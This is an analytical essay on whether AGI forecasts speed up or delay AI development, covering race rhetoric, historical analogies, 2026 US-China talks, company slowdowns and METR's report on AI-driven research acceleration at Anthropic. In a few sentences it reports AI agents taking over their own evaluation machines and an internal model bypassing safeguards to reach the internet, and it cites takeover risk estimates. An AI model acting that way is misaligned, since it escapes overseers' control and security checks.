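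If states are in a trust dilemma, talk of a race can start one by lowering *p*. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, when politicians and companies were beginning to describe AI as a race. An American official who keeps hearing that China is racing will think Chinese restraint unlikely, and a Chinese official who hears American speeches about a race will think the same about America. Both may then speed up, although neither had planned to. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers describe AI in terms that encourage cooperation. Their mechanism is plausible, but they didn't measure how much race talk had changed any budget.

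A real race wouldn't necessarily bring AGI sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could set AI back by years.

### Earlier races

Governments have raced against a rival's expected progress before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The American government first responded by setting up a committee with $6,000 to spend. It began spending heavily only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and after America entered the war. The Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion.

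By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave the work low priority, which helped make the forecast come true in Germany. The American forecast of German progress was wrong, but it helped to produce the American bomb. American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued.

The "missile gap" is a clear case of a mistaken forecast feeding an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed Soviet lead in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had very few missiles, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that they had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman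 missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that America wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

America had a long lead but couldn't see it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is the situation in which more information makes a race safer. Nobody knows whether the United States and China are in a similar position over AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) includes opposing views on whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

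The third case concerns AI directly. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand speech. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that America could lose its lead in computing. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing programme that spent about $1 billion over the next decade. American companies formed a research consortium, and Congress relaxed competition law to encourage more consortia. DARPA was also concerned about the Soviet Union, so the Japanese project explains only part of the spending.

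The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the machines it had promised, and DARPA had already cut back on AI. The forecast that a rival would succeed changed policy, but the policy did little to bring AGI closer because nobody yet knew how to build it. In 2026 researchers have methods that improve with more computing power, so a similar panic could do more to speed up AGI.

### What American officials read and what they did

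Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, makes the fullest case for racing of any AGI forecast. He argued that superintelligence would arrive soon after AGI and would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

The essay had politically connected readers. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, recommended it publicly that September. There is much less evidence that it changed policy. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the case for racing was gaining influence in American politics but had "not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy". Two and a half years after the essay, private companies still build the leading models.

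In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supplies. The recommendation came within six months of Aschenbrenner's essay and shared its central idea, but the timing doesn't show that the Commission's members got the idea from him. The Commission could not fund such a programme itself. The most similar programme to follow was the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which President Trump compared in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its purpose is to speed up scientific research in government laboratories by using AI, not to build AGI before China does.

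The best evidence that a senior official has read a forecast comes from Vice President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. That scenario has one ending in which America slows down and another in which it races on and loses control. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a Perry World House essay that harshly criticizes the scenario as speculative science fiction, quotes the scenario's account of leaders who believe they must build more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China".

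Vance's answer to Douthat followed the same reasoning. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant the race ending of *AI 2027* as a warning, but a reader can evidently understand the danger and still find the rivalry more persuasive. Vance had also opposed AI safety rules before he read *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The administration's AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*, but it was largely about data centres, energy and exports and contained little about AGI.

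### Rivalry without AGI

Many analysts think that governments would compete over AI even if nobody had ever forecast AGI. *AGI*, a set of conference slides by Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), separated the "AI race" into contests over talent, business, emerging markets and military uses. The slides quote President Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and China's plan to gain a first-mover advantage. At the time, AI could not yet write a coherent essay. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes AI as already reshaping military doctrine and industry, which is reason enough for states to protect an advantage and deny it to others.

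The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* supports both sides of the argument. It claims that the spectre of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. But it also says that an arms race in AI-powered weapons is already under way. A country that wants better drones will fund AI research whatever it thinks about AGI.

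America's most important measure against Chinese AI, the export controls on advanced chips, began in October 2022, before ChatGPT. The Biden administration justified them mainly by citing China's military modernisation. The prospect of AGI may still have had some influence, because some of the officials took it seriously. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said in 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's second term. But he had years of access to AI companies and to intelligence, so he could have formed that view without relying on published forecasts.

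China's conduct also fits ordinary rivalry better than a race for AGI. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say AGI is their goal. But the government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 mainly aims to get AI into factories, public services and consumer products, with targets for adoption in 2027 and 2030. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology widely, whether or not they had pioneered it. A government that agrees with him has little reason to panic about a rival reaching AGI a few months earlier.

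American chip policy is hard to explain by a belief that AGI is both near and decisive. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue for the US government. An official who expected the first country to build AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to let China buy chips that could help it get there first.

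Forecasts have probably intensified this rivalry a little. They give officials who already want to outspend China a more frightening reason to do it, and they may have made Congress and the White House more willing to help with power stations and permits for data centres. That help could make AGI arrive some months earlier, but this is a guess, and companies would have lobbied for the same help even without the forecasts, to serve their customers.

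### Washington and Beijing in 2026

By autumn 2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI in terms that only AGI forecasters had used a few years earlier. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the term now covers all AI, its use is weak evidence of what either man expects. China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

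Before he left for Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and warn each other directly of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). If this works, it will raise each side's confidence in the other, as Katzke and Futerman recommend. But the dialogue doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

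The competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Trump administration tightened controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better chips existed.

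EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the APEC summit Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed any global rules. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump said Americans had just invented superintelligence and led the world in it. If he believes this, his position doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

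The following day Bessent said both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That goes further than the promise Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. The dispute over chips remained open, and the two men were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

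## Can forecasts of AGI delay it?

A forecast can delay AGI in two ways. Companies or governments may believe a warning and slow down, or a bold prediction may fail and leave funders unwilling to pay for more research. Funders have pulled back from AI more than once after failed predictions, although those failures were only part of the reason. Slowing down in response to a warning was mostly a theory until 2026, when the largest AI companies called for a slowdown and two of them held back some of their own training.

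### Broken promises and AI winters

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, the linguist in charge at Georgetown, said that machine translation in several important fields might be achieved within three to five years. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the agencies had asked to review the work, reported that human translators were faster, cheaper and more accurate. Most of the funding stopped, and it took more than a decade to return.

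Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI as a whole. His 1973 report said that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had promised. Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI, had written in 1965, for example, that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast that methods which work on toy problems fail on real ones. After his report, British funding shrank to a few universities. It recovered only in 1983, when the government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project with a programme of its own.

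Slumps like these, known as AI winters, probably had other causes besides the one usually given, that researchers promised too much. ALPAC compared machines with human translators and found no shortage of translators, so machine translation would have failed the comparison even if Dostert had promised nothing. Lighthill's main objection was technical. In 1969, the US Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct military purpose, which hurt AI along with other basic science.

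The promises had also attracted some of the funding that was later cut, so overall they could have either sped up or slowed the field's progress. Even if the AI winters did reduce total funding, they probably didn't delay AGI by much, because 1970s computers were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked.

A failed forecast would do a different kind of damage now than in 1973, when no AI laboratory had paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic will still have customers if AGI hasn't arrived by 2029. But if investors lost faith in future sales, AI companies would have less computing power, and that would slow progress more than it would have when nobody knew how to use computing power to improve AI.

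### Calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic still said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. Anthropic argued that halting alone would only change who was in the lead.

A month later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement, which rests on a forecast, says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow all frontier AI development later, but they didn't ask for a pause.

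On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, an Associated Press story published by NDTV, quotes him urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that this could outrun human control. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

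Amodei's argument was partly a forecast, but events had made people more willing to listen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes his call as a response to several hacking incidents involving AI agents earlier in the year. In the best known, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that an Anthropic researcher had also just resigned with a dire warning. They say the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, but competition, the prospect of record stock-market listings and opposition from President Trump all discouraged this.

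Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, which OpenAI said put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed security safeguards and got unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI may have taken the incident more seriously because it expected stronger models soon, but it could see that the safeguards had failed without any forecast.

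### METR's report on Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to rely mainly on the companies' own accounts of how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first detailed outside investigation. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined the scores of unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and the company's forecasts for a future model, and they held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

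The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one number, so that old and new models can be compared. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR combined this with evidence it couldn't publish and concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The interval for AECI covers only part of this uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. This last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early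 scores understated its models' abilities, so part of the later rise was the scores catching up with those abilities.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, the simplest reading is that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, with AI adding the other 0.8. The guess rests partly on indirect evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier, though The Indian Express notes that these figures came from interviews and informal polls. METR also thought that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

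AI was mostly helping human researchers. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would clearly stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

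Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anyone who publishes a warning about AI progress faces this problem, because the evidence that would convince officials could also help a rival speed up.

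The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR was also willing to criticise its host. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. NDTV reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

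### From a doubling to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling might be a bigger change than it sounds, because if training compute kept growing as before, better algorithms would have to supply all of the extra progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. On that assumption, if compute and algorithms had each contributed half of the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.

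Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the requirement further. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour, close to what Anthropic's staff had reported. If the models' help keeps growing as they improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

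Each step is reasonable, but a small error in the first figure greatly changes the last. If METR's estimate were 1.3 and algorithms had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve only 1.6 times as fast. That would take about two and a half times the research labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Such an increase would still be impressive, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI will soon do all the research.

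In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, doubts that benchmark scores describe the work at all. He looked at data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. Converting the models' index scores into task lengths gives about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times too long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

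A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months if task lengths doubled every four months. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real task length rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

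Naam's figures don't refute METR's. He has little data from Anthropic, and a researcher can work much faster by handing AI dozens of 15-minute tasks, even if no model can be trusted with a whole day's work. Staff may also give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. But full automation requires AI to handle long, messy projects reliably. Naam's evidence is strongest on this point, and it makes METR's doubling look less like the start of an intelligence explosion within a year.

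### What people did with the report

Many forecasters moved their dates anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as saying that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that occurred at only about 4%. Mowshowitz thought it was right to move the dates earlier but that some people were overreacting. He also asked why they had needed METR to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

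The most prominent warning came from Paul Christiano, who had led AI safety work at OpenAI and then in the American government, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking only for himself, he thought that if nobody slowed down, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano wanted the laboratories to pause improvements in algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal them in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and an American company that saw its models going wrong would no longer be able to stop safely.

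In lectures that same month, he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out his reasons for slowing down early, so that security and oversight would be ready by the time slowing down really mattered. He also relied on evidence besides METR's. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that a burst of AI discoveries in mathematics in October had alarmed him, because something similar might happen in AI research.

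In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says that recent events were already shortening his timelines and that Christiano's interview added to this, partly because of Christiano's standing in the field. Christiano's forecast therefore seems to have affected Häggström's beliefs beyond the evidence it reported. But Häggström is an academic who writes about AI and doesn't decide when Anthropic trains its models.

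Other well-informed people moved less. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November conversation in which Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance. Both thought even the lower figure was high enough to need a serious plan.

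On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wanted stronger safety and security before training the next generation, and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

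On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI had also suggested measuring the pace of development by how well new models predict text during pre-training, and had asked its rivals to publish the same figures.

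| 2026 | Step | Main trigger | Did it stop any work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Forecast of automated AI research | No |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Incidents, a resignation and a forecast | No |
| September | OpenAI's pause | A security incident | Yes |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay | Its own view of what the next model would need | Yes |
| 30 November | OpenAI's proposed limits | Forecast of uncontrollable AI | No |

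Anthropic's delay is the best example of an expectation slowing AI development. In June the company had said it would slow down only if others did, but in November it acted alone. Anthropic could have formed this expectation without a published forecast, since METR's data came from Anthropic and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR and Christiano may still have mattered by increasing public pressure, or by giving more influence to employees who already wanted to slow down. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models entirely. The decision may also have been easier because Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing 11 days earlier.

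The delay to AGI itself is probably shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic continued its smaller experiments. If another company was going to reach AGI first, a delay at Anthropic might not delay AGI at all.

Legislators had done even less. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, let the government block dangerous training or releases, and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a new model to help build the next one. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could afford to comply but start-ups couldn't.

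Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to AI development in September, two months before METR's report, so the report can't be the reason for his position. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's objection that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. A warning may not lead to a pause even if people believe it, because people who agree about the danger can disagree about when stopping would help.

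### Warnings that look false afterwards

If a warning leads to a pause and nothing terrible happens, many people will conclude that the warning was wrong. The year-2000 computer bug is an example. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and government offices could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people credited the programmers who made the repairs, but others decided that the danger had been a hoax.

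The quiet New Year couldn't settle this, because both sides could explain it. But engineers who set test systems forward to 2000 had seen some of them fail, so at least part of the danger was real. A few unrepaired faults also did harm, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. However, Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and still had few serious problems, which suggests that a good deal of the American spending was unnecessary. The comparison isn't perfect, since those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired.

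The same problem could arise with AI in 2027. Suppose a believer gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year if nobody slows down, and a sceptic gives 10%. An observer who trusts them equally sees the year end without one. If all the leading companies had stopped work for the whole year, both would have expected this, and the observer would have learned nothing about who was right. If the companies had delayed by only six weeks, the believer's chance might have fallen to 55% and the sceptic's to 9%. The outcome would then be about twice as likely on the sceptic's view, and the observer should now give the believer only a one-in-three chance of being right. These invented numbers illustrate why the size of the slowdown matters, since a six-week delay can excuse a forecast that misses by two months but not one that misses by three years.

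Developers that don't slow down could provide a comparison, as Italy did in 2000. If progress still levels off at a company with similar models and computing power, the warning was probably wrong, but it becomes more plausible if progress there speeds up sharply. The comparison would be weak if only the leaders paused, because companies further behind might not yet have models good enough to speed up research.

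Evidence from inside the companies could help more. Anthropic could release the measurements it removed from METR's report once they are too old to help competitors. These would show whether AI was causing the acceleration before the delay. Anthropic's progress after it resumes training would also help. If AI-driven research was about to speed up sharply, the faster pace should return soon, while a slow recovery with the same staff and computing power would suggest that the earlier surge had other causes.

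In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects critics to call the forecasters discredited if the world still looks normal at the end of 2027. He thinks they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance while others were nearly certain that Clinton would win. If the public treats a quiet year as proof that the danger was imaginary, the next warning will be less likely to slow AI development, even if the year was quiet because of a pause.

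## How can the effect of a forecast be measured?

Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have delayed its next model in November 2026 if the forecasters had kept quiet. The same difficulty comes up in almost every case where a forecast seems to have sped AI up or slowed it down.

### Why forecasts and spending are hard to separate

Technical progress affects both forecasts and investment. When a much better model comes out, forecasters bring their dates forward and investors put in more money, as they would even if they had never read a forecast. Suppose each big advance brings the average forecast one year closer and separately leads companies to spend $20 billion more. An analyst who looks only at forecasts and spending will conclude that a forecast one year earlier causes $20 billion of investment, even though forecasts have no effect in this example. The analyst could try to adjust for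 progress, but would have to measure it as investors see it, including what they learn from private demonstrations of unreleased models.

Investment also changes forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting models that extrapolate from processing power, spending on hardware and the computation used in training. If companies order more data centres, a forecaster using such a model will publish an earlier date for AGI. To find out whether forecasts affect investment, economists look for something that changes the forecast but has no other connection with investment. For example, an error in a forecaster's spreadsheet would be ideal if investors read the forecast before anyone noticed the error.

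The order of events doesn't show whether a forecast had an effect, because people can act before it is published. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing their report on 5 November, so Anthropic's managers could have started reacting to the findings in October. Comparing the weeks before and after 5 November would then include that reaction in the baseline and underestimate the report's influence. If Anthropic had decided on the delay before METR arrived, the same comparison would overestimate it.

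The last obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. A medical trial can compare thousands of patients who took a drug with thousands who didn't, but AGI will arrive only once, and anyone with an internet connection can read the forecasts. The size of the effect also depends on which forecasts are imagined missing. Without *AI 2027* alone, the difference might be tiny, because investors could still read Metaculus and listen to Sam Altman, but it might be large if nobody had published a forecast of AGI since the 1990s. People who disagree about the size of the effect may have different missing forecasts in mind.

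### Moore's law

People often cite Moore's law as a technical forecast that made itself true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the most economical number of components to put on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for at least ten years, from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he judged that the industry had roughly kept to this pace but would soon slow to a doubling every two years. Part of the gain had come from wasting less space on each chip, and he thought there was little left to save. Over ten years, the slower pace multiplies the number of components by 32 instead of 1,024.

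In 1975, Moore changed his forecast to fit the technology. He would have had no reason to do so if belief in annual doubling had been enough to keep it going.

Belief in Moore's law probably mattered more in the 1990s, when the chip industry began to plan around it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, published national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, and an international version continued until 2016. Sarma and colleagues explain that the roadmaps used Moore's law as a baseline so that companies, investors and governments could plan together. The roadmaps set out what the printing machines, materials and design software for each generation of chips would have to do, and by when.

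Chip makers need all of these at once. A company that finishes a printing machine two years before anyone can supply the right chemicals will have no customers, but if it finishes two years late, it will lose customers to a competitor. So agreeing on a date is useful even if the date is somewhat arbitrary.

Moore said in 1996 that something like his law, once established, "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that companies that did not keep pace with it would fall behind. Robert Schaller quoted the remark in his 2004 dissertation, a history of how competing chip companies came to write roadmaps together. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that technical trends last partly because engineers and investors believe they will last, and spend money accordingly. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study how expectations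 guide technology, described in 1998 how researchers come under pressure to deliver a promised result once enough people expect it by a certain date.

These writers explain convincingly how Moore's law could have sustained itself, but they could not compare the chip industry with one that had no Moore's law. Moore's own remark is also ambiguous, because some of the pressure he described was ordinary competition. A chip company that slows down falls behind its competitors even if nobody has forecast the industry's progress.

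Physics explains much of the rest. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in proportion makes it switch faster without increasing the chip's power use per unit of area. Making a transistor 30% smaller in each direction halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit in the same space. Each step therefore let companies make better and cheaper chips, which gave them enough reason to keep shrinking transistors.

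Expectations couldn't keep chips improving on schedule once engineers reached physical limits. In the early 2000s Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without current leaking through the transistors, and the chips overheated. Intel dropped the plan in 2004, and more than twenty years later ordinary processors still run at roughly half the speed it expected. Intel also planned to introduce its 10-nanometre generation around 2016, but didn't sell it in volume until 2019, although its customers, suppliers and shareholders all expected it sooner.

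How often a new generation of chips arrived depended on how much companies spent, since physics doesn't explain why it happened every two years instead of every four. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace stayed fairly steady even as the work got much harder, which is what would happen if companies spent whatever it took to keep up with the forecast. But chip sales were also growing quickly, so companies could have afforded the extra research, and profited from it, without a forecast to meet.

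The roadmaps were often wrong. The 1994 edition allowed three years for each generation and predicted the 180-nanometre one for 2001, but chip makers reached it in 1999. By Merton's strict definition, this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. It may still have sped up the industry if companies tried to beat the published date. Whether a forecast comes true is therefore a poor guide to how much influence it had.

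Other technologies offer a rough comparison. In 2013 Béla Nagy and his colleagues studied the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals and energy equipment, and found that many had fallen at a roughly steady percentage rate, as chip costs had. Few of those industries had anything like the chip roadmaps. Physics and profit were probably enough to keep chips improving, while shared expectations affected the timing, perhaps by as much as the difference between a new generation every two years and one every three. That estimate is a guess, but it is consistent with how the roadmaps helped many companies get ready at the same time.

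AI companies have a similar problem, because their chips, buildings and electricity all have to be ready at the same time. A shared forecast of demand could help their suppliers in the same way. But chip engineers knew fairly precisely what the next generation of chips required, and nobody can list the requirements for AGI as precisely.

### Experiments with a second world

In an experiment, researchers can compare two versions of events, which the history of chips doesn't allow. For *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) built a website where 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. After recording how often early visitors downloaded each song, they sent later visitors to separate versions of the site. One version continued with the true download counts. In two others, they reversed the counts so that the most popular song appeared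 to be the least popular, the second most popular appeared to be second from last, and so on. From then on, they counted new downloads accurately.

The popularity of most songs moved in the direction of the false count. Because the visitors were similar and the songs were the same, the false count must have caused the difference. But it didn't permanently reverse the whole ranking, partly because the very best songs recovered. Visitors to the reversed versions also downloaded fewer songs overall. The experiment tested download counts rather than AI forecasts, and choosing a song takes almost no effort. Still, it shows that false information can become partly true when people copy each other, and that quality limits the effect.

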